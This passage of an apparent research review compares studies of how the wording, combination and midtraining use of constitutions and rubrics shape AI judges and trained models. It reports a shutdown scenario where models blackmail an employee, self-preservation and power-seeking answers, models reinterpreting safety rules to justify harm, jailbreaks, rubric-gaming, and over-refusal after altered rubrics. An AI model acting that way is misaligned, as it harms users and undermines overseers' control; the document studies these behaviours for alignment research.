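|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Ensemble of decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

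With the same original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of verdicts, a little under halfway between the 50% expected by chance and perfect agreement. Rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78.4%. It also brought the majority vote almost level with the language model in matching human choices, although the language model gained only one point, well within the margin of error.

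Clifford and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the original gap. When principles are vague or narrow, a vote can only count what they cover, but a language model can also apply criteria that aren't in the constitution, and some of its accuracy comes from those. Rewriting the principles put more of the needed information into the text, so the vote became as accurate as the model.

A decision tree checks principles one after another and branches on each vote. To reproduce a majority vote among $d$ principles exactly, where $d$ is odd, it needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points. The single tree did poorly because for 29 principles that is 16,384 end points, far too many to learn from a few hundred comparisons.

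Bai and colleagues pick one principle at random for each comparison, so the judge never has to combine principles, but the random choice affects what the preference model learns. If two of three principles favour response A and one favours response B, about two-thirds of the verdicts favour A, and the preference model learns a gap of about 0.7 between their scores. A majority vote across the three principles would favour A every time, and the preference model would learn a much larger gap.

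### The same principles with a different model

Models can also disagree about a single principle. Clifford and colleagues gave all six models the same principles and pairs of answers. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both judged that it did, they agreed on the favoured answer 72.2% of the time, or 73.0% with the rewritten principles. A single model run twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time.

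Most of the disagreement between models therefore also appears when one model repeats the task. The average agreement between models, 73%, is low partly because the weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, agreed with each of the others only 65–67% of the time on the original principles. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with one another 78–80% of the time, close to the 81% average for one model run twice. So the evidence that capable models read the same principle differently is weaker than the gap between 73% and 81% suggests.

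Models can differ much more when a principle goes against their usual preferences. Findeis and colleagues reversed a set of human preferences and had GPT-4o write constitutions to explain the reversed choices. GPT-4o matched 27% of those choices without a constitution and 66% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. One of them worked well with Claude models, though somewhat less well than with GPT-4o.

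*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared five judge models on 56 rules from a constitution. On average, all five leaned towards broad readings, but they read some rules more narrowly, and many rules produced split verdicts.

Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with the model that applies it. The text often leaves open whether a principle applies, which answer it favours and what to do when principles conflict. The model has to settle these questions before it can reach a verdict, so the constitution's effect depends on which model applies it. The text also matters, as GPT-4o's jump from 27% to 66% shows, but a developer who keeps the constitution and replaces the judge may still change the rule that the trained model learns from.

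Different constitutions can match human choices about equally well, so a good match doesn't show that a constitution is the right one. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each wrote a constitution for the same preferences, and the constitutions matched 65.7% and 66.0% of human choices, respectively. DeepSeek's principles emphasized relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o-mini's emphasized practical advice and inviting the user to say more.

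These constitutions are short lists that models inferred from noisy data. A carefully written document with explicit priorities could leave less for the judge to interpret. Clifford and colleagues suggest applying the principles with a second model or a different combination rule before training, and having people look at the verdicts that change. This check would work for either kind of document.

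### When principles conflict

Developers' specifications contain conflicts too. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, looked for them by writing requests that set two values against each other. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. In one scenario, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones, which pits social equity against business effectiveness.

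Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Judges, mostly Claude models, rated how far each answer supported a value, from 0 (strong opposition) to 6 (strong support). In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least two models differed meaningfully. In more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. On the pricing question, Claude Opus 4 argued for equity and GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

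These differences are in the models' own answers, and they could come from pretraining or other parts of training as well as from the specifications. The researchers therefore tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's public Model Spec. All five broke it 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where models disagreed strongly. Some of these violations came from conflicts within the document. For example, it requires models to assume good intentions but also restricts help with risky requests that could have a legitimate purpose.

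Conflicts and ambiguities affect judges as well. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each assessed whether answers complied with the Model Spec, and they agreed only moderately (κ = 0.42). In one case, Gemini accepted an answer that pushed back on a request, because the specification lets a model object as a conscientious employee would. Claude rejected the same answer because the user had only asked the model to transform supplied text, which the specification allows. Because agreement is this low, the measured rate of violations depends partly on which model does the grading.

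### More detailed definitions

One remedy is to write down the answers to hard cases in advance. Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested this at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They compared a one-paragraph definition of harassment with a document of more than 300 lines that includes decision rules, exclusions and worked examples, and did the same for hate speech and non-violent crime. To write the documents, they ran several models on real conversations, traced each disagreement to an unclear passage and had a person approve a correction.

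Six models then labelled 1,200 ChatGPT conversations per category, none of which the researchers had used to write the documents. The table shows how often four of the models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone was trying to cause or obtain harm. The figures are disagreements per 1,000 conversations, adjusted to reflect ordinary use, first with the short definition and then with the detailed one.

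| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |

Disagreement fell 57-fold when GPT-5.4 Mini judged harassment, the largest reduction in the study. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. For example, when Gemini judged whether a conversation contained hate speech, disagreement fell only from 2.5 to 1.7.

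Part of the reduction may come from narrower categories. The detailed documents exclude cases such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI, so models probably flag fewer conversations when using them. If two judges each flag one of the same 1,000 conversations, they can disagree on at most two, however differently they read the document. In one category, the sample contained as few as 16 positive cases under the detailed definition.

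The comparison with people is less open to this objection, because the people and the models used the same detailed documents. On 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety test with many harmful requests, three people disagreed about non-violent crime in 30.1% of conversations, while three models disagreed in 8.4%. For harassment, the rates were much closer, at 4.3% for people and 3.8% for models. People often assigned a conversation to a neighbouring category instead of checking it against each definition.

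Detailed text helps only if the judge can follow it. GPT-5.4 Nano tended to react to harmful keywords and miss the exclusions that followed them. When the strongest models still disagreed, most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda examined were ambiguous, and each model cited a different passage of the same document. Settling these cases required deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document didn't specify. The researchers labelled each conversation only once with each model and definition, and they didn't test which parts of the documents helped. It may also be easier to write instructions for sorting content into categories than for choosing the better of two acceptable answers.

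*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that detailed rubrics help with reasoning tasks but hurt with coding tasks when they include irrelevant criteria.

Judges can also come to agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. In a second experiment, Han and Kim (2026, *Agreement Without Alignment*) identified the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect. Editing the same number of less contested parts left it at 0.572, so the gain depended on which parts were edited. Agreement with expert ratings did not improve. On medical conversations and general dialogue, clarification did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

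## Models trained under different principles

The cleanest way to test whether the wording of principles affects the trained model would be to reword the principles without changing their meaning, train several models on each wording, and compare the models on new prompts. No published experiment appears to have taken this approach. Existing studies usually compare constitutions that differ in meaning or length as well as wording, and most train only one model per constitution.

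### Few principles and many

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the number of principles, but only in the supervised stage. They varied how many principles they drew from when the model revised its harmful answers, then scored the revisions with a preference model trained on human judgments of harm. The number of principles had no clear effect on the scores. They expected a longer list to produce more varied revisions, and so a wider range of answers to explore during reinforcement learning, but they didn't measure this. Many of their 16 principles also had similar meanings, so a shorter list may have given the model nearly the same instructions.

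"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" compared giving the judge one of 16 principles, drawn at random for each label, with giving it the same principle for every label. Drawing at random made the preference model's behaviour "notably more robust", though this was a qualitative judgment.

A simple calculation suggests why averaging over many principles could help. Suppose the judge picks the less harmful answer 80% of the time under 15 of 16 principles, but reads the last one as meaning the opposite and picks the less harmful answer only 20% of the time. Overall, the less harmful answer wins 76% of the time, and the preference model learns a gap of 1.17 between the two scores, compared with 1.39 if the judge had read every principle correctly. If the developer had used only the misread principle, the gap would be −1.39, and training would reward the more harmful answer. With four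 principles, one of them misread, the gap would be 0.62. Averaging limits the damage from one badly worded principle, but it also weakens the effect of a good principle that no other principle repeats.

To make overtrained models less preachy, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to steer the judge away from over-reactive or accusatory answers. The models seemed to improve, but this was another qualitative judgment, and the edit changed the meaning of the principles as well as their wording.

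In a newer study, *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model with 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and another with 15 of them. To choose the 15, they had a judge apply every principle to the same conversations and grouped the principles that tended to lead it to the same answers. They then kept principles that weren't redundant and that consistently fell into the same group. Both models started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and learned from 11,230 conversations about harmful requests, using a method similar to DPO.

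| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Resisting misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The model trained on the short list did at least as well on most tests and scored 10 points better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The study reports results for only one model per list, so the jailbreak result could be partly luck.

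Shortening the list also gives each remaining principle more weight. Kyrychenko and colleagues drew principles at random, so each one supplied about 190 labels in the long version and 750 in the short one. A Llama judge then decided whether the trained model's answer or the starting model's answer followed each principle better. The paper lists scores for the ten best-followed and ten worst-followed principles. Nine of these 20 were on the short list, and quadrupling their share of the labels raised their win rates by an average of only 1.3 points. The average win rate for the other eleven stayed level, even though the short list left them out. A likely reason is that most of the principles favor the same answer when one is clearly more harmful than the other.

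### One general principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues asked whether a model could learn good behaviour from the single idea "do what's best for humanity". They compared this idea with principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. Their general constitution expressed the idea in nine sentences with related meanings. One was about which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer, and another was about which is "less existentially risky for the human race". The researchers chose the phrasings "somewhat arbitrarily", drew one at random for each label and didn't compare them with each other.

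Their best-controlled comparison covers only preference models, not the models trained with them. They used the same questions, answer pairs and judge, and changed only the principles. One test question, for example, was whether an assistant would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals. A preference model passes if it gives "No" the higher score.

The preference model trained on specific principles did slightly better on average across nine tests of specific traits. The model trained on general principles came close on some traits but did poorly on claims to a personal identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. On 500 ordinary comparisons of harmful and harmless answers, the general principles worked better than the specific ones. On the specific traits, they worked well only in the largest preference model, which had 175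 billion parameters.

Kundu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model on a general preference model combined with human judgments of helpfulness. They compared it with a model trained on helpfulness data and the older constitution from Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers found the two about equally helpful and the general model nearly as harmless. The general model was also much less likely to express a desire for power or survival. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, the general model answered that it would not deceive or harm anyone. The other model suggested hiding the thing and building its own power.

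The two preference models in this second comparison differ in more than their principles. They learned from different questions about harm, and the researchers rounded the general model's labels to 0 or 1 but limited the other model's harmlessness labels to between 40% and 60%. Bai and colleagues had already found that processing the judge's probabilities in such ways can change the trained model.

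The general model's low scores for power-seeking may also partly reflect a broader tendency to avoid expressing preferences. It answered "No" to nearly every question about its beliefs or desires, including whether it would say that a country should welcome immigrants. In a longer answer to that question, it wrote that an AI system shouldn't express opinions on such topics. A third model, trained on the general principles without helpfulness data, became evasive after about 250 steps.

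### A public constitution and a company one

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared two complete constitutions. One was Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The other came from about 1,000 US adults, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers found two opinion groups in the votes and added the statements most popular across both groups until the list had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged duplicates and reworded each statement as an instruction to choose one response over another.

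The public constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour to encourage instead of bad behaviour to avoid. The two therefore differed in meaning, wording and emphasis at once. Anthropic's constitution repeated ideas, using the word "harmless" six times, while the public one had few repeats. When the judge draws principles at random, an idea that appears more often affects more of the labels.

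The researchers trained one model on each constitution with the method from Bai and colleagues, keeping the prompts, helpfulness data, settings and random seeds the same. The models were almost equal on MMLU (72.3% for the public constitution and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and GSM8K (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and was barely significant. (The paper calls this score harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so even the direction is uncertain.)

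The models differed more on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability bias. This fits the public constitution's principle about being accessible to people with disabilities. On a survey of political opinions, the same model's answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

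The researchers also wrote prompts designed to bring out differences, so the resulting examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice one. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Both the refusals on political questions and the explanation of scientific evidence are consistent with a constitution that stresses objectivity.

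Runs with the same random seeds still vary by chance, since they diverge as soon as their training data differ. This variation was sometimes large in Yue and Vance's experiments. A second pair of models would show whether the BBQ result is larger than this variation. The experiment also can't show whether the public constitution's wording made a difference or only its content did.

### A failure traced to the revisions

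A constitution can also affect the trained model through the supervised stage, before any judge compares answers. Problems in that stage can be mistaken for effects of the principles. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's published principles and GPT-4o as the judge. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10.

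The final model also ended some answers by repeatedly offering further help and wishing the user a great day, with a smiley. Zhang traced this fault to the supervised stage, where many of the model's own revisions contained repeated emojis, and the fine-tuned model had learned to repeat itself. Someone comparing constitutions might have mistakenly blamed a principle about politeness.

Zhang didn't clean the revisions and retrain, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It still matters for comparisons such as the one by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, in which the constitution guides both the revisions and the verdicts. Two trained models could differ because of text they happened to write while revising, even if the judge would have given the same verdicts under both constitutions.

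### Positive and negative phrasing

Kyrychenko and colleagues also studied whether principles work better when they describe what an answer should contain or what it should avoid. They had Llama 3 8B apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen the better answer. On average, the model's choice matched the human one 57.8% of the time. The odds of a match were 27% higher for positive principles than for negative ones, which would raise a 55% match rate to 61%. Principles about actions did slightly better than those about character traits.

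Positive phrasing helped a judge agree with people, but the trained models tended to follow negatively phrased principles better. Eight of the ten best-followed principles were negative, including ones against aggression and against giving medical advice. Eight of the ten worst-followed were positive, such as ones asking for friendly answers or respect for human rights.

The researchers suggest that models find specific prohibitions easier to follow than abstract ideals, but the subjects of the principles may explain the result just as well. Training on harmful requests makes a model more cautious, and a cautious answer easily satisfies a rule against medical advice but may not seem friendly. When the judge applied all 58 principles, both trained models lost to the starting model slightly more often than they won (win rates of 45.5% and 45.9%). They had apparently become better at following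 some principles and worse at following others.

Separating the effect of a principle's phrasing from that of its subject would mean training models on the same principle in both positive and negative wording. Kyrychenko and colleagues give "most reliable" and "least unreliable" as an example of the two styles, but they didn't train models on matched pairs like this.

The models followed a principle about putting humanity first among the worst, with win rates of about 25%. This is consistent with Kundu and colleagues' finding that general principles about humanity worked well only in their largest preference model. However, the model that judged the answers was also small, so it may have applied the principle badly.

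### The same criteria combined differently

Clifford and colleagues found that the rule for combining principles affects a judge's verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that such a rule can also greatly affect the trained model, even when the text of the criteria stays the same. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on rubrics, usually with three seeds per setting.

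With the usual weighted sum, an answer can make up for a serious omission by meeting easier criteria. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Three concern an emergency, including telling the user to call an ambulance, and three concern home care. An answer that covers everything except the ambulance scores 5/6, or 0.83, while one that handles the emergency fully and ignores home care scores 0.5. If the criteria are instead split into these two groups, and a group earns credit only when all three of its criteria are met, the answer that omits the ambulance loses its advantage because both answers score 0.5.

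The researchers tested this on medical questions with two measures. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, scored both. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
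|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Grouped and rewritten criteria | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When one user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single overall rating recovered slightly more, in line with Gunjal and colleagues' results.

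Grouping the criteria also changes the judge's task. The judge reads several criteria together, is told that all of them must hold, and gives one verdict for the group. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the judge reading the criteria in context, and not only from the change in how scores are combined.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. With grouped criteria, such a mention added nothing.

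Other changes helped less or had drawbacks. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly affected appropriateness. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 restored appropriateness to 49.3, but it kept the model so close to its starting point that coverage rose by less than two points. Adding one heavily weighted criterion to the original list, for answering the question and staying in scope, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. That is about as much as grouping did, but the new criterion changes what the rubric rewards and resembles the physicians' criteria.

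None of the reinforcement learning rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. The evidence that grouping criteria works better than a weighted sum is still fairly solid, since every grouped training run scored above every weighted-sum run, and a second evaluator, GPT-5.6 Luna, also preferred the grouped version on average.

### Rewording that keeps the requirement

Edits that change what a rubric favours can change how the trained model behaves. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes models that gave overly short answers or refused harmless requests after training on verdicts from altered rubrics. There is much less evidence about the effects of rewording a rubric without changing what it requires.

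In medicine, the fully rewritten version in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored only 1.9 points above the version that grouped the original criteria word for word, a smaller difference than the variation between seeds. The rewriting also added to each group a clause describing when an answer fails, so the two versions differed in content as well as wording.

In science, wording seemed to matter more. The researchers used a different measure of appropriateness there, with the same four general criteria for every question. These are the results for one seed:

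| Reward | Appropriateness in science |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 52.2 |
| Weighted sum, original criteria | 41.0 |
| Weighted sum, each criterion rewritten | 43.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 43.6 |
| Grouped and rewritten criteria | 51.0 |

Grouping alone gained 2.6 points and rewriting alone gained 2.1, but doing both gained 10.0. Over three seeds, doing both gained 7.5 points on average. The researchers think the judge applies several demanding science criteria poorly when they are pasted together, and that they must be combined into one coherent standard.

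The third row of the table comes closest to a paraphrase test. The researchers restated each criterion separately, kept its weight and still used a weighted sum. With a second seed, the gain was 1.6 points. Both margins of error include zero, so the rewording may have had no effect, although a gain of about four points is also possible. The comparison covers only the trained models, so a small effect could mean that the verdicts barely changed, or that they changed but had little effect on the model.

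The science results also depend on how the evaluator weighs completeness against focus. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna usually preferred the untrained model. Even when DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers overall, it marked them down for repetition and unnecessary material.

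Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, changed the wording of criteria during training because judges gave credit for things an answer didn't contain. When they took answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content it required, GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82% of the time. For instance, the criterion "considers the patient's location" lets a judge reward a remark about regional differences. Their method can change this to "asks for the patient's location".

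After each stage of training, a model uses the trained model's recent answers to propose clearer wording for the criteria. The method accepts a change only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a panel of reference judges and a separate review finds that the requirement is the same. By the end of training, the method had revised 45% of the criteria for HealthBench, and the average criterion had grown from 41 words to 46.

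With this method, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hard questions. Freezing both the wording and the weights of the criteria lowered the score by 3.2 points, and the wording accounted for more of the loss than the weights. Because the method selects revisions that improve the judge's verdicts, these results show the effect that helpful clarifications can have, not the effect of arbitrary rewording.

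Fan and Yoon also trained a new model with the final wording from the start. It scored 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. They suggest that the order of the revisions matters, because wording that corrects the mistakes a model makes late in training may not suit its early ones. But they trained only one model in each setting, so differences of a point or two could also be due to chance.

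## Constitutions used as training text

Developers can also use a constitution to train a model without a judge. They have a language model write documents about the constitution, such as news articles, memos and short stories that show how an AI behaves and why. They then train their own model to predict this text. Researchers call this midtraining when it comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning on conversations.

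Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about their constitution before reinforcement learning, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one of their tests, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that it will be shut down and finds evidence of an employee's affair. Training on these documents, mixed with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Several other groups use versions of this test.

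Wording could matter more here than it does through a judge. Suppose one constitution forbids helping with serious harm, and another gives the same rule with a reason. If a judge returns the same verdicts under both, with the same confidence, the training data are identical. But documents based on the two constitutions will differ, and the model learns from every token of them. Training minimizes

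$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is one of the $N$ tokens in the documents and $p$ is the probability that the model gives it after the preceding text. A reason that never changes a verdict can therefore still change the model.

The model is usually trained on thousands of documents that restate the constitution in different ways, not on the constitution itself. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, even discarded documents that copied twelve words in a row from their rules. After this rewording and filtering, swapping one word in the constitution for a synonym would probably have little effect. These experiments also produce no verdicts from which to calculate transmission, so they compare the trained models directly.

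### Two explanations for the same preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation changes what a model learns from identical examples. They wrote two specs for a model with the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed these tastes to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American culture. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

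The two models generalized differently. When asked about art, transport and fashion, which the conversations didn't cover, the affordability model preferred cheaper items. The other model agreed more often with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training seeds.

The documents might have had this effect without the cheese conversations, since reading about a model that values American culture could make any model more pro-American. Li and colleagues found weaker effects when they left the conversations out. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, reconstructing the parts of the method that weren't public, and measured whether the documents do more when the conversations follow:

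$$\text{interaction} = (\text{both} - \text{conversations only}) - (\text{documents only} - \text{neither})$$

Each term is the share of answers that fit the value in the spec. If the shares are 75% with both documents and conversations, 55% with conversations only, 60% with documents only and 50% with neither, then adding documents raises the share by 20 points with conversations and by 10 points without them. The interaction is 20 − 10 = 10 points.

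Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, it was 16 points for the American value and −4 for affordability. Mistral Nemo had the opposite pattern, with 1 point for the American value and 20 for affordability. Each condition had only one seed, so chance may explain some of the inconsistency. The evidence that documents can shift a model's values is therefore stronger than the evidence that they determine how it interprets later examples.

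### Rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues next used the email test. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment. They trained Qwen models on documents about this spec and then on conversations that followed it. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on the conversations, with written reasoning included, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results, with drops from 67% to 3% and from 51% to 11%.

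The documents' advantage may shrink with more fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations to 80,000, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning.

The researchers also compared three specs with the same five core rules. The shortest stated only the rules and the behaviour they required. Another added the reasons for each rule, and a third divided each rule into many subrules, making it as long as the spec with reasons. The researchers generated the same amount of training text from each spec.

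Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules. Li and colleagues also looked for policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The spec with reasons worked better than the one with subrules, and length can't explain the difference because the two were equally long. A reason adds information about what a rule is for, which a model can use in cases the rule doesn't mention. The experiment shows that this extra content can change the trained model. It didn't test whether two wordings of the same reason would have different effects.

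### A second test of reasons

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little benefit from including reasons for the rules in a constitution. They wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The first gave no reasons. The second gave only one, that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the one about America. For example, its reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

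The researchers trained the models on documents, then on example answers, and finally with a Claude judge that rewarded answers that followed the constitution. The models learned the reasons as well as the rules. When asked to explain a choice, the model trained with the third constitution mentioned American interests.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for breaking a rule by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. All three ended up giving harmful answers about equally often. Before 92% of these answers, the models argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original gpt-oss-20b argued this way in only 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. Such arguments were about equally common with all three constitutions, although explanations had nearly eliminated this kind of reasoning in Li and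 colleagues' models.

Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Li and colleagues gave reasons that addressed the purpose of each rule, while an appeal to American interests does little to clarify what counts as harm. Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded harmful answers directly, which may outweigh the effect of any stated reason.

Before that reward was applied, the email test results slightly favored Li and colleagues' finding. The models with no reasons or assigned rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, while the one with value-based reasons took them about as often. But each constitution had only one full training run, so this difference could be due to chance.

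### The order of the documents

The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes a study led by doctoral student Desiree Cho. Cho and colleagues used a 120-billion-parameter base model and 394 million tokens of documents about Anthropic's constitution. They kept the underlying values the same and varied their presentation.

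They extracted 40 values from the constitution and calculated how similar each one's description was to the others. They sorted the values into four groups, from the most central to the least: core ethics, identity and wellbeing, safe conduct, and honesty. Two models were trained on the groups in this order, and two were trained on them evenly mixed. Within each pair, one model's documents included a block of explicit reasoning, and the other's had it removed. A control model was trained only on ordinary text.

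The researchers tested all five models after midtraining, after fine-tuning on conversations and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. At these three points, the models trained on the constitution blackmailed 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points less often than the control. They also did better on AI safety questions that were unlike those in the documents.

Order and reasoning blocks either had no effect or had one that faded. For example, right after midtraining, the models with reasoning blocks more often chose a compliant but ethically worse option when values conflicted, but this difference later faded. Some benefits of the constitution also faded. The trained models initially resisted user pressure better than the control, but this advantage disappeared after fine-tuning.

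Cho and colleagues say the result on order needs further study. The test was mild because the last three groups differed little in centrality (the four groups' average similarity scores were 0.632, 0.598, 0.588 and 0.578). The researchers also compared only one order with an even mix, and not with its reverse. The result doesn't conflict with the finding that the order of criteria in a judge's prompt can shift scores, because a judge reads all the criteria together, while here the order affects only when the model sees each document.

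### Do the two main results conflict?

Li and colleagues found that explanations matter, while Cho and colleagues found that presentation has little effect. These findings are mostly compatible, because adding reasons changes what a model can learn from the documents, whereas reordering the documents doesn't.

The result for the reasoning blocks is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' study, because the blocks resemble explanations but had no lasting benefit. Anthropic's constitution already explains many of its values, so documents without the blocks probably still contained reasons, which may be why adding the blocks made no lasting difference. Cho and colleagues trained no models on bare rules, the condition that did worst in Li and colleagues' study. They also acknowledge that their reasoning blocks may not have been precise enough to teach the model anything different.

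Cho and colleagues suggest that documents work mainly by making ethical behaviour a more prominent topic. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. OpenAI trained one model on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same amount about AIs that behave badly. On questions similar to the documents, the first model gave better answers. But after training on mathematics and coding, both models did at least as well as a model trained without such documents on every broader conversational test, and usually about as well as each other. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the topic more prominent, and so help the model learn good behaviour later.

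In Li and colleagues' experiment, reasons worked better than subrules even though the amount of text was the same, so prominence alone wouldn't explain the difference. Prominence would fit Khursheed and colleagues' results better. It's therefore unclear from these two studies how much the explanations themselves contribute.

The subject of the documents matters. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used nearly the same process to generate about 45 million tokens from Claude's constitution and another 45 million from a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. They trained small add-ons on each set for models with up to 8 billion parameters. The add-ons based on the constitution made models more resistant to jailbreaks, while those based on the handbook made them less resistant. The gain therefore came from the constitution's content, not the documents'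 style. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the constitution's specific arguments from that of its general subject.

### What makes a useful document

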